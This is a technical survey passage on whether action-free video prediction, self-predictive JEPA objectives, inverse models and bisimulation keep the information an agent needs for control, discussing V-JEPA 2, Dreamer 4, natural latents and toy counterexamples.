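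Almost the same argument applies to the controllable state. In an Ex-BMDP each image reveals its endogenous state, so a perfect predictor merges two endogenous states only if every action gives them the same next-state probabilities. Suppose the robot sets its lamp at every step with the commands "on" and "off". The lamp's current setting then doesn't affect the next image, so a predictor can drop it. An inverse model would keep the setting because it reveals the last command, but the robot hardly needs to remember a setting it can change at every step.

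The proof relies heavily on the $a$ in the first equation. A model that sees only video learns an average over whatever the people or robots in the video tended to do:

$$P(x'\mid x)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\,P(x'\mid x,a).$$

Two images can match on this average and still differ in what a particular action would do, which makes counterexamples to action-free prediction possible. Recording the actions solves this problem only for actions that appear in the data.

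The proof also assumes that the encoder has unlimited capacity, because it must keep everything that helps predict any pixel, including those showing clouds. An encoder that copies the whole image also meets the condition, so the proof shows that prediction preserves the information needed for control, but not that it produces a simpler representation.

Ni and colleagues tested how predicting extra detail affects performance by adding between 16 and 256 random numbers to the measurements that simulated robots receive. As the noise grew, agents that predicted observations deteriorated much faster than agents that predicted their own representations. The observation predictors still beat an agent with no prediction loss, even though that agent did not have to model the noise. On 20 grid-world tasks with clean observations and rare rewards, observation prediction did best. All of these agents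 knew their own actions and none learned from camera images, so the results support detailed prediction in general more than prediction from video.

### Self-prediction and collapse

Many details in a video are unpredictable. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the exact position of each blade of grass in a field. A model that predicts pixels has to predict such details, while a model that predicts representations can ignore them. This is the idea behind joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA encodes both the visible part of the video and the part to be predicted, and its predictor is trained to predict the second representation from the first.

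Because the encoder now helps to set its own target, it can lower the loss without learning anything. Ivashkov and colleagues describe the worst case, in which the encoder gives every image the same representation and the predictor always outputs it. The loss is then zero, but the representation is useless. The encoder can also cut the squared error a hundredfold by shrinking every representation to a tenth of its size. Reward prediction would rule out a constant representation wherever rewards vary, but passive video has no rewards.

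The usual remedy is a stop-gradient. With the action included, the loss for one step is

$$\big\|g(\phi(x),a)-\bar\phi(x')\big\|_2^2,$$

where $g$ is the predictor and $\bar\phi$ is a copy of the encoder, or a slowly moving average of its past versions. Training moves the prediction towards the target but doesn't move the target towards the prediction. A constant encoder would still have zero loss, so the remedy has to work by keeping training from arriving there.

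Ni and colleagues prove that a stop-gradient on the target prevents collapse in a simple case. If the encoder and predictor are linear, training proceeds in very small steps, and the predictor is always the best one for the current encoder, then the matrix $\phi^\top\phi$ keeps its initial value, so an encoder that starts with 50 independent directions still has 50 at the end. They also tested nonlinear encoders with 50-number representations on simulated robots. When gradients also flowed through the target, returns fell and the encoders lost many of their independent directions, more than they lost with a stop-gradient.

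However, the theorem concerns how many directions survive, not which features they encode. The same is true of most other remedies that Ivashkov and colleagues list, such as penalties that keep the coordinates varied and uncorrelated or push the representations towards a Gaussian distribution. Their own remedy, an inverse model, does select features, but it needs actions.

### From internet video to a robot arm

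The practical argument is that video is easy to get and actions can be added later. V-JEPA 2 is the best-known test of this argument. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) introduced the first V-JEPA and showed that an encoder could learn useful features by predicting representations alone. For V-JEPA 2, Assran and colleagues scaled this up to a billion parameters and more than a million hours of video. During training, the model predicts the representations of hidden patches from the visible ones. The hidden patches can be anywhere in the clip, so the task includes more than forecasting what comes next.

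They then froze the encoder and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict the next frame's representation from the current one and the robot's action. This stage used under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, about one hour for every 16,000 hours of video. They call these recordings unlabelled, meaning without rewards or task descriptions. The recordings do include the position and orientation of the robot's hand and the state of its gripper, seven numbers in all, and the change in these numbers from one frame to the next serves as the action.

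The robot receives a picture of the goal. It samples many action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and measures how far the predicted representation is from the goal's. It then samples again around the best sequences, and after several rounds it carries out the first action and starts over. Assran and colleagues tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot behaviour.

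| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

For picking and placing, the robot also received two pictures of intermediate stages, which removed much of the need to plan ahead. Because the model must infer the direction of the robot's axes from the picture, the researchers had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

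A second comparison, with Cosmos, bears more directly on what to predict. Cosmos is a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video and then adapted to the same robot data. It needed four minutes to choose each action, against 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never completed a pick-and-place task. More video was evidently not enough to make up for a slower and less suitable kind of prediction. Neither baseline is a planner with an encoder trained only on robot data, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the million hours of video contributed to V-JEPA 2-AC's performance.

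Supporters argue, with good reason, that the irrelevant features such an encoder keeps need not affect planning. When the robot compares plans, a cloud outside the window adds the same amount to every plan's distance from the goal, because no plan can move it. The cloud therefore doesn't change which plan ranks best, much as the solar panel's bonus didn't change which policy was best. This works only if the representation and the predictor keep the cloud's contribution separate from the arm's.

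The encoder's training target matters too. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a target encoder to predict pixels, froze it, and then trained a second encoder to predict its representations. Because the target is frozen, it can't collapse along with the second encoder. At a billion parameters, an encoder trained with their method, SALT, gave a robot world model 89% success, compared with 66% for V-JEPA 2. Neither SALT nor V-JEPA 2 trained its encoder on actions, so the gap shows how much control can improve without them.

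### More actions and larger predictors

Meta's successor to V-JEPA 2-AC makes the claim that actions can be added with little data look weaker. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of activity with recorded actions from 12 kinds of robot, more than 100 times as much data as V-JEPA 2-AC used. On a real arm, the largest model grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50%, and picked and placed them in 27%. The pick-and-place rate is lower than V-JEPA 2-AC's, but the robot received only a picture of the final state and had to work out the intermediate steps itself.

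The project began with the V-JEPA 2 encoder but had to abandon it. Predictors beyond a certain size often collapsed even though the encoder was frozen, and adding data made training unstable. Switching to the newer V-JEPA 2.1 encoder (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, *V-JEPA 2.1*, 2026) solved the problem. V-JEPA 2 computed its loss only on the hidden patches. V-JEPA 2.1 also computes it on the visible patches, which ties each part of the representation to a place in the image (TechTalks, *Why Meta's V-JEPA 2.1 model is a massive step forward*, 2026).

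V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1 are about equally good at classifying images and videos, and V-JEPA 2 scores higher on a test of intuitive physics. V-JEPA 2.1 is much better at estimating depth and outlining objects. Zholus and colleagues suspect that this spatial detail matters most for a robot's world model, though the encoders also differ in size and training, so the comparison isn't controlled. If this suspicion is right, tests of video understanding are a poor guide to an encoder's value for control. But V-JEPA 2.1 also learned without actions, so a supporter of passive prediction can fairly count the improvement as a success.

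The same project shows that a representation can be sufficient for control without being readily usable. In a simulated kitchen, predictors learned to move the hand to a target after about $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations of training. Moving while holding an object took about $3\times10^{20}$. Getting around an obstacle took about $10^{21}$, and also required the final phase of training to use sharper images and have the model predict ten steps ahead instead of two. Pushing an object towards a target took about $10^{22}$. In the pushing task, the arm starts and ends in the same pose, so only the object's position distinguishes the goal from the start. All the predictors used the same frozen encoder. Since the large ones succeeded, the encoder must have preserved the object's position, and the small ones must have failed because they couldn't predict how a push would change it.

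### Dreamer 4 and Minecraft

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) supports the case for prediction with Dreamer 4, an agent that plays Minecraft. Its encoder learns to reconstruct partly hidden images, and a second network predicts how the encoded frames change. The agent then practises inside this model. It trained on 2,541 hours of recorded play, without playing the game. Finding a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. It was the first agent to find a diamond after learning from recordings alone.

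That agent had the action labels for all 2,541 hours, as well as rewards that the researchers derived from logged game events. The evidence that few labels suffice comes from a separate experiment, in which the model saw all the video but the actions for only part of it. The researchers measured how closely its predictions matched real footage, on a scale where 0% is a model trained without actions and 100% is a model trained with all of them:

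| Data with actions | Pixel accuracy | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 85% | 100% |
| The ordinary game world only, tested in two others | 76% | 80% |

The last row is the most striking because the two other worlds look quite different, with lava and black towers in place of forests, and the model was trained on them only with video that had no actions. It learned what the buttons do in one world and applied this in the others. But these scores are for predicted images, and a few wrong pixels can matter a great deal if they show whether a block broke. Hafner and colleagues didn't train an agent inside the model that had 100 hours of actions, so it remains open whether such an agent would reach the iron pickaxe.

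One baseline, VPT, is a reason to be cautious about the view that passive prediction is enough. This earlier OpenAI agent learned by imitation from 270,000 hours of YouTube footage, using actions guessed by a model, and rarely got further than making sticks. A newer imitation agent did better with about a hundredth of the data, learning only from recordings with the true actions. The two agents also differ in design, so the action labels may not explain the whole gap.

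Other results favour prediction more clearly. An imitation agent that started from Dreamer 4's world model outperformed one that started from Gemma 3, a general vision-language model with far more pretraining. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) tested an earlier Dreamer by stopping either the reward and value losses or the image-reconstruction loss from shaping the representation, and found that performance depended mainly on reconstruction. Both world models had access to the agent's actions, so these results are evidence that reward needn't shape the representation, but they leave open whether actions must.

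### Whether the world fixes the abstraction

Some researchers argue that the learner's purpose hardly matters, because the structure of the world determines which summaries are useful. If so, encoders trained on rewards, actions or plain video should learn similar representations. The best-known version of this view is the Platonic representation hypothesis, put forward by Huh and colleagues in 2024. They observed that models' representations become more similar as the models improve, even between image and text models, and proposed that all the models are approximating one underlying reality. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports some convergence among action-conditioned world models too, though not for every architecture.

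Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that similarity between models can't establish what the models represent. They borrow an argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If an internal state responds to dogs, and also to horses in poor light, correlation alone doesn't settle whether it stands for "dog" or for "dog, or horse in poor light". They suggest looking at how the rest of the system uses the state, which makes the task relevant again. They accept that the evidence may support the weaker claim that different models learn similar statistical structure. That would be enough for the argument about abstractions if it held for the features that matter.

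Whether better models represent things more similarly depends on how one measures similarity. One method takes each item in a test set, finds its ten nearest neighbours in each of two models, and counts how many the two lists share. If they share four, the overlap is 0.4. Another method, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the models' tables of similarities between all pairs of items. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026), the trend appeared clearly only with neighbour overlap. Huh and colleagues themselves found it very weak with CKA.

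Gröger and colleagues (2026) then showed that model size biases CKA. In a very wide representation, random vectors are nearly all at right angles to each other, so two unrelated models can produce almost the same similarity table, with high similarity between each item and itself and almost none between different items. Once they corrected for width and depth, the trend in CKA disappeared, but the models still agreed about near neighbours. They propose an "Aristotelian" view in which models share local structure but not overall geometry.

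Bangachev and colleagues think that more than chance is at work. They model a representation as

$$f(X)=A\,\big(Z(X)\odot M(X)\big)+\eta .$$

$Z(X)$ is a list of ones and zeros showing which attributes item $X$ has, and it is the same for all models. The other three terms differ between models: $M(X)$ gives the weight of each attribute, $A$ gives each attribute a direction, and $\eta$ is noise. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each attribute by its weight. Items that share many attributes are then neighbours in every good model, while larger distances depend on the weights. As evidence, the researchers extracted such attributes from many models and found that they usually matched better across models than the original representations did. Language models also agreed more about common words than about rare ones, which is expected if scarce data makes $\eta$ larger.

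This explains much of the convergence, but it can't settle which attributes a state abstraction should discard, because the analysis assumes that every model gives each attribute present at least some minimum weight. An encoder that learns from rewards to ignore clouds gives them zero weight. The theory therefore applies to models that keep every attribute and differ in emphasis, whereas a state abstraction is useful because it leaves some of them out.

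### Natural latents

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth developed, also holds that a wide range of learners will settle on the same summaries. Wentworth and David Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which this must happen. Take two parts of a scene, $X_1$ and $X_2$, say a traffic light and its reflection in a puddle. A variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent for them if it satisfies two conditions:

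$$\text{mediation: } P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda),\qquad \text{redundancy: } H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0 .$$

Mediation means that once $\Lambda$ is known, neither part gives further information about the other. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, since $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty. The colour of the light meets both conditions if the light and the reflection each show it clearly and have nothing else in common, such as camera noise.

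Two learners that use natural latents must have the same summary, though perhaps under different names. Suppose one learner uses a variable $\Lambda$ that mediates between the parts $X_1$ and $X_2$, and another uses a variable $\Gamma$ that is redundant, so that $\Gamma=f(X_1)=g(X_2)$. Given $\Lambda$, the two parts are independent, so $f(X_1)$ and $g(X_2)$ are independent too. But these are the same quantity, and a quantity that is independent of itself given $\Lambda$ can't vary once $\Lambda$ is fixed. So $\Lambda$ determines $\Gamma$. If both variables are natural latents, each determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions for conditions that hold only approximately.

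The result applies to learners that already agree on the probabilities of everything they observe. An agent trained with a bisimulation loss may never learn those probabilities, because it needs only the part relevant to reward. A natural latent may also not exist. For example, if ripples make the reflection show the wrong colour a fifth of the time, the puddle no longer reveals the colour with certainty, and no variable meets both conditions exactly.

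In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published *Natural Abstractions*, a detailed critique of the wider programme. They argued that the theorems then available fell well short of showing that most learners converge, that several applied only in infinite limits, and that hardly any experiments had tested the idea. The results on approximate natural latents partly answer the objection about infinite limits. They also objected that the definitions depend on how one divides the world into variables, which matters directly for control.

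Suppose the customer's address appears once, on the parcel's label. The address is redundant if the variables are successive frames, because every frame shows it, but not if they are patches of a single image, because no other patch reveals it. A traffic light that changes at random at every step is redundant between the patches showing the light and the puddle, but not from one frame to the next. The robot needs both the address and the light, but neither choice of variables makes both redundant. The clouds, which fill many patches and drift slowly from frame to frame, can be redundant under either choice.

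## Whether prediction drops information that control needs

A perfect predictor provably keeps enough information for control if it takes the agent's action as an input. A model given only video lacks this input, so it can predict the video as well as possible and still discard information the agent needs. More video doesn't help, because keeping that information wouldn't improve the predictions.

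### A ring with reversed buttons

Suppose a robot stands on a ring of ten positions and can press two buttons, A and B. The camera image also shows a flag. When the flag is up, A moves the robot one position clockwise and B moves it one position anticlockwise. When the flag is down, the buttons do the reverse. A coin flip decides whether the flag is up or down at each step.

In a video of someone pressing the buttons at random, the flag makes no difference to how the robot moves:

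$$P(\text{clockwise}\mid\text{up})=P(A)=\tfrac12,\qquad P(\text{clockwise}\mid\text{down})=P(B)=\tfrac12.$$

The next flag doesn't depend on the current one either, so every future frame has the same distribution whatever the current flag is. A passive predictor can therefore discard the flag without making its predictions worse.

An agent that uses the predictor's encoder can't tell which way a button will move it, so it wanders at random whatever it presses. If there is a charger on the opposite side of the ring, this agent needs 25 steps on average to reach it, while an agent that sees the flag needs five.

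Inverse models and bisimulation both keep the flag. If the robot moves clockwise, an inverse model needs the flag to infer whether someone pressed A or B. If the charger gives a reward, pressing A next to it earns that reward under one flag value and moves the robot away under the other, so the two states aren't bisimilar.

Action labels are enough to fix the predictor, without an inverse model or rewards:

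$$P(\text{clockwise}\mid\text{up},A)=1,\qquad P(\text{clockwise}\mid\text{down},A)=0.$$

A model that predicts the next image from the current representation and the action now has to keep the flag.

The result also depends on how the person pressing the buttons chose between them. If they chose A 70% of the time, the robot would move clockwise 70% of the time with the flag up and 30% with it down, so the flag would help a passive predictor. But an expert who always heads for the charger moves the robot the same way under both flags, so the flag again doesn't help prediction. Passive prediction can therefore drop the flag when the behaviour in the video is purely random or perfectly skilled.

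Misra and colleagues exclude such cases when they prove that forward prediction can learn the latent state from video without exogenous noise. They assume a positive margin

$$\beta=\inf_{s_1\neq s_2}\mathbb E_k\big\|P(x_{t+k}\mid s_1)-P(x_{t+k}\mid s_2)\big\|_{TV}>0,$$

which means that any two latent states lead to measurably different future frames. They argue that this holds in almost all navigation tasks, because there is usually some place that the agent can reach from one state but not from the other. On the ring with random presses, the margin is zero.

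### What action labels add to self-prediction

Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which features self-prediction selects with and without actions. In their simplified linear setting, each action $a$ multiplies the expected value of a feature by a number $\lambda_a$, its eigenvalue, at every step. An encoder with room for only a few features keeps those with the highest scores. Without action labels, the score is the square of the average eigenvalue. With labels, it is the average of the squares, and the two differ by the variance across actions:

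$$\operatorname{mean}_a(\lambda_a^2)=\big(\operatorname{mean}_a\lambda_a\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}_a(\lambda_a).$$

The delivery robot's lamp is a feature with value +1 when on and −1 when off. If the robot randomly toggles the lamp or leaves it alone, the eigenvalues are −1 and 1 respectively. Their average is 0, so the lamp scores 0 without action labels and 1 with them. A cloud feature with an eigenvalue of 0.9 under both actions scores 0.81 either way. An encoder with room for only one of the two keeps the cloud feature when it has no action labels and the lamp when it does.

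Khetarpal and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions, including symmetric transitions and uniformly random actions, are impractical. Still, in their tests on grid worlds and classic control tasks, two reinforcement-learning algorithms did better overall with action-conditioned self-prediction. An objective that selected features by the variance alone did badly because it dropped features that matter for estimating value.

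Even with action labels, self-prediction has a weakness that image prediction doesn't, because its encoder helps to set the target. Suppose the encoder gives the robot the same representation after a clockwise move as after an anticlockwise one. The predictor can then output that representation for both buttons and be right every time. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models*, prove that an inverse model always pays for such a merger. If two actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ occur with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and the encoder merges their outcomes, the mean squared error in inferring the action is at least

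$$\frac{p(1-p)}{d}\,\|a_1-a_2\|^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of components in an action. For equally common pushes of +1 and −1, the error is at least 1, which the model achieves by always guessing 0.

Shi and colleagues tested this on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. When the training scenes came in 24 visual styles, planning with an action-conditioned JEPA succeeded 9.1% of the time, and adding an inverse loss raised this to 77.2%. With only one style, the JEPA succeeded 72.2% of the time without the inverse loss. Self-prediction can therefore lose information about the effects of actions, but how much it loses depends heavily on what else is in the images.

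### Which objectives are sufficient

*Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) studies three common training objectives. Each maximises a mutual information $I(X;Y)$, the amount by which knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. The paper calls an objective sufficient if every encoder that maximises it merges only states with the same optimal action values, which is the condition $\phi_{Q^*}$ in Li and colleagues' chain. Here $z_t$ is the representation at time $t$.

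| Objective | Formula | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward information | $I(z_{t+1};z_t,a_t)$ | Yes, if reward depends only on the state |
| State-only information | $I(z_{t+k};z_t)$ | No |
| Inverse information | $I(a_t;z_{t+k}\mid z_t)$ | No |

The proof for forward information uses the fact that encoding a state can't add information about the future. The objective therefore reaches its maximum when $z_t$ and the action carry as much information about the next state as the full current state and action do. Since future rewards depend on future states, $z_t$ then also carries all the information the current state contains about the return of each action.

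**State-only information.** The counterexample has four states. From states 0 and 3 the agent moves to state 1 or 2, and from there it moves back to 0 or 3. Only state 2 gives a reward, and reaching it takes different actions from 0 and from 3. If the agent acts randomly and the encoder keeps all four states separate, the encoded next state has 2 bits of uncertainty, and knowing the current one removes 1 bit. If the encoder merges 0 and 3, the uncertainty is 1.5 bits, and knowing the current encoded state still removes 1 bit. Both encoders maximise the objective, but planning with the merged states earns only half the optimal return.

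**Inverse information.** In the second counterexample, the representation merges two states in which different actions lead to the reward. The delivery robot might reach a fork where a sign shows whether the customer is on the left or the right. After the robot has turned, the image shows which branch it took, so an inverse model can infer the action without the sign. Rakelly and colleagues show that also training the encoder to predict the current reward wouldn't help, because the reward at the fork is the same whatever the sign shows. Adding self-prediction to the inverse and reward objectives would help, because an encoder that separates the rewarded branch from the unrewarded one can predict its own next representation only if it keeps the sign.

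Rakelly and colleagues then tested the theory on a simple video game, *catcher*, in which the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. They trained each encoder on 50,000 steps of random play, froze it, and trained an agent on its output. The agent can't control the fruit, and the inverse encoder represented the fruit's position poorly. Agents with that encoder learned more slowly and reached lower returns. In a second version, the agent also had to open a gripper to catch the fruit. The state-only encoder represented the fruit but not the gripper, and a decoder's predictions of whether the gripper was open were about as accurate as guessing. The forward-information encoder worked well in both versions.

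The gaps widened when random coloured circles filled the background. They remained when the circles moved smoothly, although Rakelly and colleagues warn that a more complex moving background could overwhelm forward information too. The inverse encoder still fell short when trained on an optimal agent's play. The paddle's movement reveals the action, so a one-step inverse model can predict even an expert's actions without representing the fruit.

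In a footnote, Rakelly and colleagues point out an exception to the guarantee for forward information. Suppose the reward depends on whether the action matches a variable that changes at random at every step. Unlike the flag on the ring, this variable has no effect on the next state, so even an action-conditioned predictor can ignore it.

### A feature that is neither controllable nor predictable

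Pendharkar built this exception into an experiment. The images are 12 by 12 grey pixels. A 3-by-3 patch in one corner shows a single bit, and the rest is a striped pattern whose motion is completely predictable.

The experiment has a two-by-two design in which a bit is either controllable or uncontrollable, and either relevant or irrelevant to reward. A controllable bit changes in response to the agent's action, while an uncontrollable one changes on its own. If the bit is relevant, the agent earns 1 when its action matches the bit and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant bit does not affect reward.

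A further setting, which Pendharkar calls the predictability knob, is the probability that an uncontrollable bit keeps its value from one step to the next. At 0.5 the bit is an independent coin flip at each step, and at 1 it never changes. The best action matches the current bit at every setting, so the knob changes how predictable the bit is without changing whether the agent needs it. Irrelevance therefore can't explain why an encoder dropped the bit.

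Pendharkar trained the same encoder architecture with six objectives, using 20,000 transitions and three runs for each. A linear classifier, or probe, then tried to read the bit from the frozen representation. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50, and Pendharkar counts the bit as kept at 0.75 or above. The uncontrollable bits in this table are coin flips:

| Objective | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, relevant |
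|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Self-prediction | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Self-prediction given the action | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Self-prediction with a controllability term | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Inverse dynamics, random actions | – | – | – | 0.52 |
| Inverse dynamics, mostly optimal actions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Self-prediction with reward | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

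Only the reward-grounded objective kept both relevant bits and dropped both irrelevant ones. It also needed few reward labels. The probe's accuracy on the uncontrollable, relevant bit was 0.72 with rewards on 1% of transitions. It passed the threshold at 0.77 with rewards on 2%, or about 400 transitions, and reached 1.00 with 5%.

Neither collapse nor small representation size explains why self-prediction lost the bit. The representations still used about 40 independent directions, and enlarging them from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised the accuracy only from 0.51 to 0.56. Results were similar in a small grid world, where self-prediction scored 0.51 and training with reward scored 1.00. The objectives that used actions scored about 0.6 in the grid world, but their scores varied a lot between runs.

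Inverse dynamics kept the uncontrollable, relevant bit only when the agent in the recordings usually chose its actions based on it. Because the agent's action can't change the bit in this environment, the images contain no trace of the action, and the bit is the only clue to what an expert did. The encoder in effect learns to imitate the expert, as ACRO's encoder probably did on expert recordings.

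**Lost controllable bits.** An action-conditioned model can predict a controllable bit perfectly, yet it scored 0.51 on those bits too. An inverse model needs such a bit, but the version with a controllability term clearly kept it in only one of three runs. A low score in the last column therefore doesn't show that unpredictability was the cause. Self-prediction can reach zero loss without the bit, and the moving stripes give the encoder plenty of other predictable content. The knob provides better evidence. In another environment with 32-by-32 images, self-prediction scored 1.00 when the bit never changed and 0.61 when it was a coin flip.

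These environments are all tiny and synthetic, and Pendharkar claims only that the failure exists, not that it is common. Pixel reconstruction may have succeeded because the images are small. The patch covers 9 of 144 pixels, about 6% of the picture. A distant traffic light covers a much smaller share of an image, so a model with limited capacity could leave it out with little effect on its reconstruction error.

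Pendharkar gives the on-policy bisimulation distance between the two values of the bit as 1.0. As with the randomly changing light in the earlier example, that figure holds only for a policy that always chooses the same action. The distance is 0 for the random policy in the main experiments, so an encoder that matched the on-policy metric would also lose the bit, and only one that matched the ordinary metric would keep it.

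### Where controllability and predictability fail together

It is tempting to combine prediction with an inverse model so that each keeps what the other loses. This works for the falling fruit and for the flag on the ring, but not for Pendharkar's bit. With random actions, the objectives compare as follows:

| Relevant feature | Passive prediction | Inverse model | Ordinary bisimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
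| Falling fruit | keeps | can drop | keeps |
| Flag that reverses the buttons | can drop | keeps | keeps |
| Bit that changes at random and affects only reward | can drop | can drop | keeps |

An encoder may keep the bit even if its objective doesn't require it. But if the encoder drops the bit, more training on the same objective won't necessarily bring it back. The designer can either have the model reconstruct everything, including the distractors, or use some rewards. Jha and colleagues use reward labels to learn a separate group of features that are relevant but uncontrollable.

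Researchers have disagreed about whether an agent needs such features. Wang and colleagues built their method around features that are both controllable and relevant. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, object that a policy needs every feature that affects present or future reward, whether or not the agent controls it. A driver, for example, has to respond to other vehicles and to the weather. Wang and colleagues partly agree, since they warn against ignoring the wind when sailing, and their argument covers only features that add to the reward independently of what the agent does. It doesn't cover Pendharkar's bit, whose effect on reward depends entirely on the action.

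### Persistence of real features

A defender of prediction can reply that relevant features in the real world rarely behave like coin flips. The weather lasts for hours, and other vehicles move smoothly. Suppose a traffic light changes every 30 seconds on average and the camera takes ten frames a second. The light then keeps its colour from one frame to the next with probability 299/300. If red and green are equally common, the current colour provides about 0.97 of a possible 1 bit of information about the next colour, whereas one coin flip provides no information about the next.

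Prediction can preserve a feature whose appearance was unpredictable. A player can't foresee which card the dealer will hand over, but the card then stays in the player's hand, so representing it helps predict later frames. Prediction is most likely to drop features that last for less time than the gap between the frames a model learns to predict.

Relevant features also tend to have visible consequences. A red light makes cars stop, so representing the light helps a model predict traffic even if it can't predict when the light will change. Pendharkar's bit, by contrast, affects only the reward, which isn't in the image. But the ring example shows that visible consequences can cancel out when a model isn't given the actions.

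Discarding unpredictable information can also be an advantage. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) compares predicting representations with predicting whole observations in a simulated control task. Predicting representations was more robust, and its advantage grew as observations became noisier and plans became longer. However, the noise was irrelevant to the task by design, so the experiment didn't test what happens when an unpredictable feature matters.

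The reply is convincing for traffic lights, vehicles and weather, but weaker for brief signals, such as a hand wave meaning "stop" or a warning lamp that flashes once. Experiments are needed to find out how much these signals matter, and Pendharkar suggests first testing a large pretrained encoder, such as the one in V-JEPA 2-AC, on a task where the robot isn't given its goal.

A fuller test would use recordings of real driving or robot work. Researchers would label the features that change the best action, measure how long each one lasts, and check whether a frozen encoder keeps it. They would then train one agent on that encoder and another on a copy tuned with a few reward labels. If the reply is right, the frozen encoder should lose only very brief features, and the agent with the tuned encoder should earn little extra reward. If the frozen encoder also loses long-lasting features, such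 as the colour of a distant traffic light, unpredictability can't be the explanation. A more likely one would be that slow background features compete for the encoder's limited space.

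## Whether video without actions can reveal what an agent controls

An encoder that keeps everything in a video can't lose a feature the agent needs, but it doesn't separate what the agent controls from other things that move. The frames alone don't show which changes the agent's commands cause, as with the delivery robot's blinking lamp. How much a learner can infer from the frames depends mainly on whether the background has its own dynamics.

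### Video without a persistent background

Misra and colleagues first analysed the easier case, a block MDP in which the noise in one image is independent of the noise in the next. The learner trains an encoder that assigns each image one of a limited number of codes. The encoder then stays fixed while an agent learns a task by trial and error from the codes alone.

They studied two ways of training the encoder. Forward modelling predicts a later frame from the code of the current one. In temporal contrastive learning, a model receives two frames and judges whether they come from the same video, a given number of steps apart, or from different videos. Both methods recover the latent state from a polynomial number of videos, under these conditions:

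- Coverage: any state that the agent could reach at a given step appears at that step in at least a fraction $\eta$ of the videos.
- Margin: any two states lead to measurably different future frames, by at least $\beta$.
- Whoever acts in the videos ignores the noise in the images.
- The learner's choice of models includes the correct one.

With $S$ states, $H$ steps per video and $n$ videos, forward modelling gives an image of any state the right code with probability at least

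$$1-\frac{4S^3H^2}{\eta^2\beta}\sqrt{\frac1n\ln\frac{|\mathcal F||\Phi|}{\delta}} .$$

Here $|\Phi|$ and $|\mathcal F|$ are the numbers of encoders and predictors the learner chooses from, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. Halving the margin quadruples the number of videos needed for the same accuracy, and halving the frequency of the rarest state multiplies it by 16.

The guarantee is polynomial but can still require an impractical number of videos. With 10 states, 10 steps, $\eta=0.05$ and $\beta=0.5$, the formula guarantees an error below 1% only with more than $10^{21}$ videos. The more important part of the result is that the number of trial-and-error episodes the agent needs for a new task doesn't grow with $|\Phi|$, because the encoder has already learned from video how to interpret images.

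Misra and colleagues consider the coverage condition realistic for games, since players stream many hours of play and the videos needn't show the task the agent will later learn. Coverage is harder to achieve for states that people avoid, such as skids, which videos of careful drivers would rarely show.

The guarantee for contrastive learning has the same form but a different margin, which is never larger than $\beta$ and can be as small as $\eta^2\beta/4H^2$. In the example above, this lower value is 160,000 times smaller than $\beta$. But a contrastive model only has to make a yes-or-no prediction, so it can be much simpler than a model that predicts whole images.

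### One maze out of many

No such guarantee is possible in general once the background has its own dynamics. For any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, Misra and colleagues construct a family of small worlds in which an encoder with at most

$$2^{\frac{1}{4\varepsilon}-1}$$

codes isn't enough. In at least one of these worlds, the agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible by more than $\varepsilon$, however much video the learner had and however long the agent practises. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ the limit is $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million codes, although the controllable state takes only two values. With action labels, a learner can solve the same worlds from a polynomial number of episodes.

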